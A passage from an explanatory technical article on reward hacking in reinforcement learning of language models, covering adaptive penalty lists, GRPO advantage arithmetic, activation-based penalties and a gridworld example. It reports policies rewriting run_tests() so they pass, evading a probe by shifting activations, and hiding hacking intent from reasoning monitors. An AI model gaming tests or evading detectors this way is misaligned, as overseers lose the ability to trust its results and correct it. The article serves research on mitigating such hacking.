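5. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled rollout triggers it.

The search runs in the background. Training continues with the old list until the new one is ready, which lets Baldo and colleagues use a slow, capable model for the search.

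The small sample limits what GLM 5.2 can find. If a habit appears in 1% of rollouts on every prompt, the chance that a sample includes it on two or more prompts is about 4%. The chance rises to 47% for a habit in 5% of rollouts and 99% for one in 20%. The real chances are lower, because only rollouts with a positive advantage count as evidence. A habit is therefore likely to be fairly common before it receives a penalty.

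Sampling can also remove a penalty too early. If the last step uses the same 32 rollouts, a habit that remains in 1% of replies would have a 72% chance of losing its penalty at each check. A removed penalty can be added again later. In the story-writing run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and again, with a new description, at step 45.

### How the deductions add up

A deduction of 0.5 has a definite meaning here because both reward models in the experiments are *Bradley–Terry models*. Their training fits the difference between two scores to the probability that people prefer one response to the other:

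P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference)).

If two responses differ by 0.5 points, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 62% of the time. Deducting 0.5 points from that response cancels the preference. Each further penalty a response triggers deducts another 0.5 points.

| Penalties triggered | Total deduction | Preference that the deduction cancels |
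|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 88% |

If the reward model gives a much higher score to replies with a certain habit, one penalty is too small to reverse the incentive. Suppose it predicts that people will choose a reply that asks several questions at once over an otherwise similar reply 75% of the time. The reply with several questions then scores 1.1 points higher. One 0.5-point penalty still leaves it 0.6 points ahead, and it falls behind only if it triggers three.

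Replies often receive several penalties, partly because the entries overlap. Five of the 20 penalties in the counselling run, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern unrequested explanations of why an exercise works or a symptom matters. If all five had been on the list together, a reply that explained a breathing exercise at length could have lost 2.5 points. However, the duplicate check compares candidates only with penalties currently on the list, so some of the five may be retired penalties that were added again under a new name.

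Overlapping entries give Dynalize a kind of adaptive weight. When GLM 5.2 keeps producing new descriptions of the same habit, the total deduction for that habit rises, although each entry still deducts 0.5. Dynalize does not check whether the total is the right size.

### Counselling and short stories

Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on two tasks and compared it with training on the reward model's score alone. Each run lasted 200 steps.

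In the first task, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply in a conversation with a patient. The prompts came from 10,000 samples of real conversations, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements of replies. The conversations are private and the reward model is proprietary.

Baldo and colleagues measured quality independently of the reward model using the *MindEval* benchmark (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025). One language model plays a patient with a detailed life history, the model under test plays the counsellor, and a judge rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. Pombal and colleagues found that none of 12 leading models reached an average of 4. Those scores aren't directly comparable with the ones below, because Baldo and colleagues replaced the official patient and judge, both Claude models, with GLM 5.2 to save money.

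In the second task, the policy wrote short stories for 12,414 prompts from LitBench, a public collection, and a public reward model scored them. EQ-Bench Creative Writing measured quality with a score from 0 to 100, based on GLM 5.2's ratings of 96 stories on 22 criteria.

| Task and training | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
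| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality first improved and then fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. With penalties, quality ended 0.45 points higher in counselling and 4.8 points higher in stories, although the reward model's score was lower. That score was only 0.08 lower in counselling, which corresponds to a preference of 52%, but 1.26 lower in stories, which corresponds to 78%.

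Instead of adding penalties, a developer who watched the benchmark could have stopped the unpenalised run at its best checkpoint. Compared with that checkpoint, Dynalize's late-training advantage shrinks to 0.15 points in counselling and 1.9 in stories, so early stopping would have captured more than half of the gain. Scores also declined under Dynalize, though more slowly, falling by 0.12 points in counselling and 1.6 in stories between its best checkpoint and step 200.

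The counselling gains were concentrated on one of MindEval's five criteria.

| MindEval criterion | Reward model only, steps 150–200 | Dynalize, steps 150–200 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.54 | 3.73 | +0.19 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 3.98 | 4.32 | +0.34 |
| Assessment and response | 3.37 | 3.72 | +0.35 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.51 | 3.79 | +0.28 |
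| AI-specific communication quality | 2.52 | 3.66 | +1.14 |

About half of the total gain came from the last criterion, which covers naturalness, repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Most of the penalties target these same qualities, so they were most likely to show an effect on this criterion. Clinical accuracy improved much less.

### Which habits the penalties caught

By the end of the unpenalised counselling run, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 habits on Dynalize's list. The average reply showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start. After training with penalties, the average was below two. With a penalty of half a point per habit, that difference is worth more than one point of reward, while the policy lost only 0.08 points of reward-model score.

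In one published example, a patient said that irritation "kinda took over" before they could pause. The policy trained without penalties opened with "Okay", reviewed the patient's week, set a task for a family brunch that morning and listed three ways to do it. The policy trained with penalties briefly asked what had happened as the irritation built up.

The opening "Okay" at first spread as fast under Dynalize as without penalties. It stopped spreading only when a penalty that explicitly covered it was added at step 47. This penalty targets conversational filler and includes "Okay, so" as one of its examples.

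The most common habits never disappeared. Three penalties stayed on the list to the end because the policy kept triggering them at low rates:

- telling patients what they have realised before they have said so;
- asking several questions at once;
- opening with filler.

Rarer habits, such as putting dashes between nearly all clauses or reassuring patients that an exercise won't be a burden, disappeared within a few steps of being penalized. The list tended to grow because the common habits persisted and GLM 5.2 kept finding new ones.

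In the story task, no penalty mentioned "galactic", the word that came to dominate the unpenalised stories. The closest penalty, added at step 40, targeted plots that raise a character's importance to cosmic proportions, which addressed the underlying fault more directly than banning the word would have. Other penalties targeted villains who change their minds after one short speech, endings that continue long after the plot has finished, and fragments of garbled text.

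GLM 5.2 was asked only for clear flaws, but a few of the 15 story penalties describe devices that good writers use, such as repeating a line from the prompt as a refrain or building a whole society as an allegory.

The habits also spread to text that the reward model never scored. In the unpenalised story run, the share of the policy's private reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. Researchers read such reasoning to monitor what a model is doing, so a penalty scheme that covers only the final answer can miss part of the damage.

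### Longer conversations

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether longer conversations would solve the problem without penalties. The reward model might score a reply that begins with "Okay" lower if its input shows that the last three did too. They let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and rewarded it with the average score. Quality again rose and then fell without penalties, but stayed high with them. Some of the 13 penalties in this run matched earlier ones, including the ones for stacked questions and for questions that offer a choice of answers.

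In this version, a conversation loses 0.5 points for each penalty its replies trigger, no matter how many of them trigger it. Opening all four replies with "Okay" therefore loses the same 0.5 points as opening one that way, even though the repetition is what makes such an opening irritating.

### Retraining the reward model

An alternative to a growing list of penalties is to correct the reward model. Dynalize helps with this by identifying the habits and supplying rollouts that show them. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs of counselling replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. The researchers added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 examples in the original training set and trained a new reward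 model.

The policy also hacked the new reward model, whose score kept rising during training while the MindEval score rose and then fell. Adding penalties again gave better results. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences (78.48% and 78.61%), so accuracy did not indicate how easily a policy could exploit either one.

In the published lists, the 15 penalties from this run overlap with the earlier ones more than Baldo and colleagues suggest in describing them as mostly different. At least six concern habits that the first list already covered. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists, and a second new entry describes nearly the same thing. Two others concern repeating the patient's words before asking a question, one concerns explaining the clinical rationale, and one concerns offering a menu of answers. The new pairs evidently did not stop the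 reward model from rewarding these habits.

The way the pairs were built may explain this. The two replies in a pair can differ in many ways besides the penalised habit, so the reward model may learn from one of those other differences. A simple comparison of averages can pick out the wrong feature for the same reason. The preferred replies also had to score well with the original model, which would tend to preserve any of its biases that were not on the list.

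Some of the new penalties suggest an overcorrection. One penalizes ending a conversation with a single cold word, such as "Night." Many penalties on the first list targeted wordiness, so unpenalized replies were probably shorter, and a reward model trained to prefer them may have learned to overrate brevity.

One failed round doesn't show that retraining is futile. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the whole process four times with small language models. In each round they collected new preferences on the latest policy's outputs, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Hacking decreased from round to round, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and a little hacking remained after four. Baldo and colleagues stopped after one round, and their pairs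 came from the penalty list rather than from new human judgements. Retraining might have done better with more rounds and fresh judgements, but it would have taken much more work than adding a penalty to a run already under way.

### Whether the list needs to change

The comparison with unpenalised training shows that Dynalize's penalties helped, but not how much of the benefit came from changing the list during training. Measuring that would require a third run with a fixed list, such as the final 20 penalties applied from the first step.

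Related work on *rubrics* comes closer to such a test. A rubric is a set of written criteria, usually specific to one prompt, that a judge uses to score an answer. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research reports with citations. During training, a language model compared several reports on the same question and added criteria for their strengths and weaknesses. One weakness was copying source text word for word to make the citations look precise. Training with only the initial criteria gave an average benchmark score up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued.

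Shao and colleagues also use a different rule from Dynalize's for dropping criteria. They remove a criterion if all reports on the question receive the same score for it, and they keep those whose scores vary most. A criterion that changes every score in a group equally has no effect under GRPO. Dynalize keeps a penalty even if every reply triggers it. Because Dynalize uses one list for all prompts, a penalty that has no effect on one group may still affect another, but it can't reduce a habit that appears in every reply to every prompt.

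Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested fixed criteria against changing ones more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a wide range of requests and measured how often its answers beat GPT-4.1's. With fixed criteria, the win rate peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Adding two general criteria against hacking delayed the fall until about step 220. With CARE, which changed the criteria throughout training, the win rate was still improving at step 300. A version that only repaired exploited criteria stayed fairly stable but levelled off at a lower win rate, so some of CARE's advantage came from making vague quality criteria more demanding.

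CARE looks for hacks by comparing the highest-scoring rollout with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. The comparison revealed the hack, and CARE added a criterion that ruled out programming scripts.

Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of CARE's decisions about hacking when it had a reference answer and with 67.1% when it had none. Dynalize has no reference answers and relies on the signs of the advantages, a cautious prompt and a requirement for evidence from two prompts. Baldo and colleagues don't report how many of its penalties a psychologist or an editor would endorse.

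A response that breaks one of CARE's rules against hacking earns zero, however well it does on the other criteria. Li, Song and colleagues found that this *veto* worked better than averaging the rule with the other criteria, because averaging lets the policy offset a violation by scoring well on the rest. Dynalize's subtraction has the same weakness. But a veto would work badly with Dynalize's list, because a good counselling reply would score zero for opening with "Okay", and a mistaken entry would do far more harm than it does under subtraction.

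### How strong the evidence is

Outsiders can't repeat the counselling experiment with the same conversations and reward model. The story experiment used public prompts and a public reward model, so it is the better candidate for an independent check.

All the quality scores came from language models, and GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks. If GLM 5.2 is biased against a harmless habit, it can penalise that habit in training and then reward its absence in the evaluation. Baldo and colleagues checked for this in counselling by having two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate the same conversations. Dynalize's late-training advantage was 0.46 and 0.64 points in their ratings, compared with 0.45 in GLM 5.2's. The story scores had no such check, and GLM 5.2 still played the patient in every counselling conversation.

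Agreement between language models is also weaker evidence than agreement with clinicians. Pombal and colleagues compared their original judge with four psychologists on which of two models had handled the same patient better. The judge agreed with the psychologists' average in 67% of cases, and individual psychologists agreed with the average of their colleagues in 59–68%. The judge was therefore about as reliable as one clinician, on a question that clinicians often answer differently. Three of the five people behind Dynalize also worked on MindEval, so they know the benchmark well, but it is a less independent test.

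Each run trained on a single task with similar prompts. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of tasks could produce more complicated hacks, which would be harder to find. If 32 rollouts were spread over ten tasks, GLM 5.2 would get about three from each, and a behavior confined to one task would rarely appear on two prompts.

The judge adds the most compute during training. Over 200 steps it checks about 102,000 rollouts, while GLM 5.2 reads fewer than 1,300. The judge checks each rollout for all penalties in one call, so the number of calls doesn't grow with the list, but each call still runs a model about as large as the policy.

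Dynalize can't penalize a habit until it appears in the rollouts, and by then training has already reinforced it. *RubricArmor* (2026) raises this objection to all criteria that change during training. It instead simulates the policy's attempts at hacking and repairs the rubric before reinforcement learning begins. The overlap between Dynalize's lists suggests a simpler precaution. Developers who train repeatedly on the same task could start each run with the penalties from the last one and use the search to find new ones.

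## How a penalty changes the policy update

The penalty weights and the list determine how many points a rollout loses. The effect on the policy also depends on the other rollouts in the group, because the optimiser uses advantages, which compare each reward with the group's average. If every rollout in a group loses the same number of points, the average falls by the same amount and the update doesn't change.

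### Three hacks and one honest failure

Suppose the policy answers one programming exercise four times. Three rollouts rewrite run_tests() and earn 3.5 points each. The fourth is a genuine attempt that compiles but fails the tests, so it earns 0.5. A perfect detector flags the three hacks, and each loses λ points.

The table shows the advantages before and after dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in a training run.

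| λ | Reward of each hack | Group average | Advantage of a hack | Advantage of the failure | Hack, after division | Failure, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.75 | +0.75 | −2.25 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

Without the division, a penalty of 2 cuts the hacks' advantage to a third, so training still reinforces them, but more slowly. A penalty of 3 makes all four rewards equal, so the group has no effect on the policy. With a penalty of 4, the update makes hacks less likely.

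If all four rollouts are hacks, each earns 3.5 − λ, the average is also 3.5 − λ, and every advantage is zero. No value of λ makes any difference. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. If each rollout gets one of two rewards, the first with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

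With 16 rollouts per prompt, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments, a policy that hacks 95% of the time produces only hacks in 44% of its groups. At a 99% hacking rate, this rises to 85% of groups. A penalty introduced after a hack has become dominant therefore has few groups left to act on.

### Dividing by the spread

With the division, the rows for λ = 0 and λ = 2 are identical. In this group, a penalty below 3 changes nothing at all. To see why, let p be the share of hacks in the group and let the rest be honest failures. A hack earns g = 3 − λ points more than a failure. The advantages are (1 − p)·g for a hack and −p·g for a failure, and the standard deviation is |g|·√(p(1 − p)). Dividing removes the size of g and leaves only its sign. As long as g is positive,

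a hack has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and
a failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)).

When g is negative, both signs flip. The penalty works like a switch that trips at λ = 3. (In practice the programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which matters only when g is close to zero.)

This derivation extends a known property of GRPO. Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update on a prompt depends on the fraction of the group's rollouts that are right. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in the extreme case of two rollouts, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

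Wong and colleagues divided by the standard deviation, so the switch may partly explain why a penalty of 1.5 points had no effect on hacking in the programming exercises. Their detectors made mistakes and some of their groups included correct programs, so the calculation doesn't describe every group in their runs. Dynalize omits the division, so even a penalty too small to reverse the incentive slows the spread of the penalized behavior.

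Groups with three or more reward levels behave differently. The next table shows the advantages after division for a group with one correct program, one hack and two honest failures.

| λ | Correct program | Hack | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +1.35 | +0.58 | −0.96 |
| 2 | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Here every increase in λ lowers the hack's advantage, because the penalty pushes the hack's reward below that of the correct program, which stays at 3.5 points. The hack's advantage also turns negative at a lower λ, at any value above 2. A rollout has a negative advantage when it earns less than the average of the others, and the other three average 1.5 points.

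A weak penalty thus works only on prompts that the policy sometimes solves honestly. It also becomes less effective as hacking spreads, because a group of rollouts is less likely to include an honest success. If 12 of 16 rollouts hack and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the chance that all four honest attempts fail is 41%. If 15 hack, the chance that the one honest attempt fails is 80%.

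If all four rollouts hack and the detector misses one, the missed hack has an advantage of 0.75λ and the others have −0.25λ. After division by the group's standard deviation, these become +1.73 and −0.58 for any positive λ, so the update favours the undetected hack just as strongly at a penalty weight of 0.1 as at 10.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports this kind of cancellation in real training runs. Language-model agents earned 10 points for completing a household task in a text simulation, plus a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining differences in reward between attempts came from the prediction reward, and the division scaled them up. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the prediction reward. All three runs had advantages of similar size and ended with success rates of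 1% or less. Removing only the division restored the success rate to the level of training without the prediction reward.

That experiment used a bonus, but the algebra is the same for a penalty. Wang states that the coefficient cancels only when no other part of the reward varies much within the group, and that it matters again once another part varies by a similar amount.

### Removing or moving the division

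The division also magnifies noise. At a penalty of 2.9, hacks are only 0.1 points ahead of failures but still get the full +0.58. A difference that small could come from an erratic judge. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that omitting the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the reward was a noisy score from a reward model. Omitting it made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

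Omitting the division can also cause problems. *GDPO* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of outputs had the correct format, but none did without the division.

A third option is to normalise each part of the reward separately and apply the weights afterwards. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) recommends this when a rule adjusts the weights during training. Adding the penalties to the reward before normalising makes all the terms share one standard deviation, so raising the weight of one penalty also changes the influence of the reward and of every other penalty.

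In their version, the penalty has weight λ and the reward has weight 1 − λ, so the weights add up to 1. In the group of three hacks and a failure, each hack then gets an advantage of 0.58 × (1 − 2λ). This is +0.29 at λ = 0.25, zero at 0.5 and −0.29 at 0.75, so the penalty acts gradually again. However, λ can no longer be interpreted in points. In a group like this one, the threshold is λ = 0.5 whether a hack earns 3 or 30 points more than a failure. A group made up entirely of hacks still has no effect on the update, because neither the reward nor the penalty varies within it.

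Girgis and colleagues found that their method stayed within its limits more reliably than the shared division did in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task. They acknowledge that the method no longer optimises the original objective exactly.

### Penalising a direction in activation space

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, also studied models that could rewrite run_tests(), with the same rewards of 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two small models that had not been through the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that later models received. In both models, hacking came, went and came back:

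1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but the new tests contained real checks that the model's own program failed. These hacks earned little.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the exercises, and seldom succeeded.
3. After that they returned to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that couldn't fail, and successful hacks took over.

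The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for each model. Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest solutions earned too little reward, and tested this in two ways. First, they used easier exercises. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never relapsed, but Llama solved fewer and still relapsed. Second, they capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each step's update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner hacking returned. The second test is more convincing because it changes only how much the model learns from solving the exercises.

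Their remedy is a penalty based on the model's internal activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, in which one sentence took an illegitimate shortcut and the other didn't. In one pair, somebody closes support tickets without fixing the problem because the metric counts closures, and in its partner they fix the problem. For 60 of the pairs, Wu and Tang subtracted the activations for the honest sentence from those for the shortcut sentence and averaged the differences. The result is a direction d in activation space. The score of a rollout with activations h is the projection

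s = h·d.

The direction correctly ordered all 20 remaining pairs. A random hack outscored a random non-hack 97% of the time, compared with 51–57% for directions for wordiness, formality and code style. Wu and Tang describe the penalty as taking h from the last token of the prompt, but that would give every rollout in a group the same score, so the activations presumably come from the rollout itself.

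The penalty applies only to rollouts with a positive z, where z is the number of standard deviations a rollout's score is above or below its group's average. If low scores earned a bonus, the policy could gain reward just by lowering its score. The one-sided rule removes that incentive only among rollouts already below average. A rollout that moves from above average to below it still gains, because it escapes the penalty.

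The penalty has a strength α, set to 2, and takes one of two forms. The additive form subtracts α·z from the reward. The multiplicative form multiplies the reward by 1 − α·σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1 as z increases.

| Method | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: exercises solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
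| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the direction while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Wu and Tang measured the hacking rate with the loophole open and the share of exercises solved with it closed. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B solved 15.2% and 6.8% of exercises when trained without a loophole, and the multiplicative penalty brought them most of the way back to those rates. It also cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B, though the results table doesn't show how much results varied between runs. The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku with a general prompt, clearly outperformed the additive penalty.

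### Before or after normalisation

Wu and Tang apply both penalties before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so that the division won't undo them. But in the group of three hacks and one failure, the division cancels a penalty of 2 because it comes after the penalty. The same happens in any group that contains only hacks and honest failures, as long as each hack loses the same amount and that amount is less than 3. Wu and Tang's reason holds when the penalty is large enough to push hacks below the honest failures, or when the group contains a third reward level, such as a correct program.

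If all hacks in a group share one score and all other rollouts share a lower one, each hack in the worked example has a z of 0.58. The additive penalty subtracts 1.15, which leaves the hack at 2.35 points, still well above the failure's 0.5, and the division then restores its full advantage. The additive penalty weakens as hacks become more common, because z shrinks. At α = 2, it can push hacks below failures only if hacks make up less than about 31% of the group.

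At α = 2, the multiplicative penalty multiplies the hack's reward by −0.28, reducing it to about −1 and reversing its advantage. Because σ(z) is never below 0.5 for a penalised rollout, every hack with an above-average score ends with a reward of zero or less at this α. At α = 1, the hack would keep 1.26 points and stay ahead. This fits the experiment on Phi-4-mini, where hacking fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2 and then levelled off. Wu and Tang attribute the multiplicative form's success to its focus on high-reward rollouts. The calculation suggests a more specific cause: the multiplicative form reverses the hack's advantage, and the additive form often doesn't.

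In a group without hacks, the same formula should also penalize correct programs whose shortcut scores are slightly above average, lowering them from 3.5 points to zero or less. But when Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini without the loophole, it solved 15.0% of the exercises with the multiplicative penalty and 15.2% without the penalty. The difference may be small because correct programs tend to have lower shortcut scores than failed ones.

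A penalty applied after the division would avoid the cancellation. Subtracting 0.3 from each hack's normalised advantage would reduce it from +0.58 to +0.28 in the worked example, and from 0 to −0.3 in an all-hack group. But the advantages would no longer sum to zero, which makes updates noisier.

### A toy world with an exact penalty

In all these cases the penalty only approximates the error in the proxy. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a small world where the penalty equals that error. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to a bin, or hide dirt under a rug. The proxy reward counts cells that don't look dirty, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Trained on the proxy alone, the robot covered two cells and delivered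 nothing.

Osei then charged a cost of 1 for each covered cell and 1 for dirt that the robot still carried at the end of the episode, and subtracted 2 × cost from the reward. The multiplier of 2 stayed fixed. Over an episode,

proxy reward = true reward + cost,

where the proxy reward is the rise in the number of clean-looking cells. Delivered dirt adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward. Dirt that the robot covers or never delivers adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost.

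Subtracting the cost with a weight of 1 turns the proxy into the true reward, while a weight of 2 gives the true reward minus the cost. At a weight of 2, covering dirt or picking it up too late to deliver it is therefore worse than leaving it alone. The penalty for late pickups could teach a robot to stop working near the end of an episode.

If something keeps the cost at or below a limit K in every episode, the identity gives a guarantee:

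true reward ≥ proxy reward − K.

A robot that makes three cells look clean with a cost of at most 1 must have delivered at least two units. This cost limit would hold in each episode, whereas multipliers enforce limits on averages. It doesn't guarantee any cleaning, since a robot that does nothing also satisfies it. Osei suggests enforcing the limit by ending the episode or blocking the rug after K violations, but didn't run that version. Blocking the rug wouldn't be quite enough, because the robot could use it K times and then finish with undelivered dirt.

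The guarantee depends on several features of the toy world:

- The robot can raise the proxy only by covering dirt or picking it up, and each wrongly credited cell is worth exactly one point.
- It carries at most one unit, so a single check at the end finds all the undelivered dirt.
- The program records every violation without error. If a detector missed some, the recorded cost could stay within K while the real cost exceeded it.
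- The designer knew both ways of cheating in advance.

In the experiment, the penalised robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four units. Osei describes the robot's policy as also free of abandoned dirt, but its recorded cost was 1. Since the robot covered nothing, that cost must come from dirt it never delivered.

The improvement also had other causes. Half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the first robot never had, and training lasted 800 episodes instead of 500. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards the unpenalised robot's. The penalty removed the reason to hide dirt, but the robot evidently needed examples to learn to clean honestly.

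### When the penalties change during training

An adaptive penalty changes the reward function during training. Suppose 60% of replies open with "Okay" and a new penalty deducts 0.5 from each of them. The average reward immediately falls by 0.3, although the policy hasn't changed. A falling reward curve may therefore mean only that new penalties were added, so developers also need to plot the reward before penalties.

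Comparisons within a group stay fair as long as the same list of penalised habits applies to the whole group. However, Baldo and colleagues train on rollouts up to eight steps old, so for a few steps after the list changes, an update can still reinforce a habit on the new list.

The prompt usually contains no information about which penalties are active, so the policy can't adjust to them. Even when the prompt includes this information, the policy may make little use of it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a mathematics experiment in which the penalty for a wrong answer varied and the prompt included its size. A policy that doesn't use this number trains as if every wrong answer received the average penalty, and the trained model behaved much like such a policy.

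A penalty that is only active some of the time can be too weak on average. Suppose the reward model overrates a habit by 0.4 points, and a penalty of 0.5 is active half the time. The average deduction is only 0.25, so the habit keeps growing. If rewards are also divided by their standard deviation within each group, and each group has only two reward levels, the habit would on balance neither grow nor shrink. The 0.4-point advantage when the penalty is off and the 0.1-point disadvantage when it is on would then produce equally strong updates in opposite directions.

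The switch at the threshold also affects rules that adjust the weight. As λ rises towards 3, nothing changes in groups that contain only hacks and failures. At the threshold, the penalty takes full effect in those groups all at once, which is another way a multiplier can be made to oscillate.

### Overlapping penalties

When several penalties describe the same fault, as some of Dynalize's did, the extra deductions also affect replies without the fault. Suppose two good replies earn 2 points each and two mediocre ones earn 1 each, and one of the good replies has the fault.

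| Deduction for the habit | Good reply without the habit | Good reply with the habit | Each mediocre reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty of 1 point | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Three overlapping penalties of 1 point | +1.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |

With one penalty, the update discourages the mediocre replies. With three, the large deduction pulls the group's average below their reward, so the update reinforces them. If the procedure then divides by the standard deviation, the gap between the unpenalised good reply and the mediocre ones shrinks from 2.3 to 0.9. The policy learns less about quality because the deduction for one fault accounts for so much of the spread in rewards.

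### Reinforcing failure

A heavy penalty can also reinforce complete failures. At λ = 4 in the first example, the program that failed its tests has an advantage of +0.75, the highest in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this to +1.73, and the result is the same for any weight above 3. One honest failure among 15 penalised hacks would have +3.9. The optimiser cannot distinguish a serious attempt with a small bug from an empty function that compiles, so it reinforces both equally.

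In this way a penalty can replace hacking with useless answers, as in the runs with strong graded penalties where the model stopped solving exercises. Wong and colleagues also saw the model begin to write trivial, extremely simple statements in the biography task. To counter this, they added another penalty of up to one point for text below a reading grade of 15. With this penalty in place, models that hacked often wrote biographies at grades of 25 to 30 or more.

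Correct answers in the group offer better protection. If a correct program replaced one of the three hacks in the first example, the average at λ = 4 would be 0.75, and the failure would have an advantage of −0.25. This is another reason to include exercises the policy can sometimes solve.

Screening also avoids the problem, by removing the three hacks. The failure then has nothing to be compared with, so its advantage is zero. But when screening removes many rollouts, more groups are left without a usable comparison, and each step trains on less data.

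## What the optimiser cannot know about a penalised feature

Screening and penalties both act only on the rollouts that a detector flags. A policy can avoid them by dropping the fault, or by keeping the fault and dropping only the features that trigger the detector. Designers want the first change, but the optimiser treats the two alike because both raise the reward.

There is an argument that training will usually produce the second change. It has three premises:

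1. For each rollout, the optimiser receives the text and a number, but no reason for the number.
2. When several changes would avoid a penalty, training favours the one that gives up the least proxy reward.
3. The fault earns the excess proxy reward, while the sign that the detector responds to often earns little.

If all three hold, the policy loses less reward by dropping the sign than by dropping the fault. It then switches to an unpenalised behaviour that earns nearly as much proxy reward, a move called *substitution*.

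The first premise holds for every method in the GRPO family. The second applies only to behaviours that the policy samples, because an update can't reinforce a rollout that never occurs. Whether the third holds depends on what the fault is. If the opening "Okay" is the whole fault, dropping the word removes everything the designers objected to. If the reward model overrates a chatty manner and "Okay" is only a sign of it, the manner can remain without the word.

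When Wong and colleagues penalised hacks with a probe, the policy came to evade the probe in two ways. At first, it wrote hacks of a kind that the probe already misjudged in the original model. Later, when hacking had become common, the policy's internal activations shifted, so that the probe gave the same text a lower score than it would have given with the original model's activations. The deduction from the reward was enough to cause this shift, even though the policy never received the probe's scores as input. Penalising a model's visible reasoning carries a similar danger, as Baker and colleagues reported in 2025, because the model may keep hacking but stop writing down its intention to do so.

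### Ten hacks and one honest answer

Suppose a policy has eleven possible behaviours. Ten are hacks, which earn 2.0, 1.9 and so on down to 1.1 points. The eleventh, honest work, earns 1.0. The detector detects every hack on the penalty list and no others.

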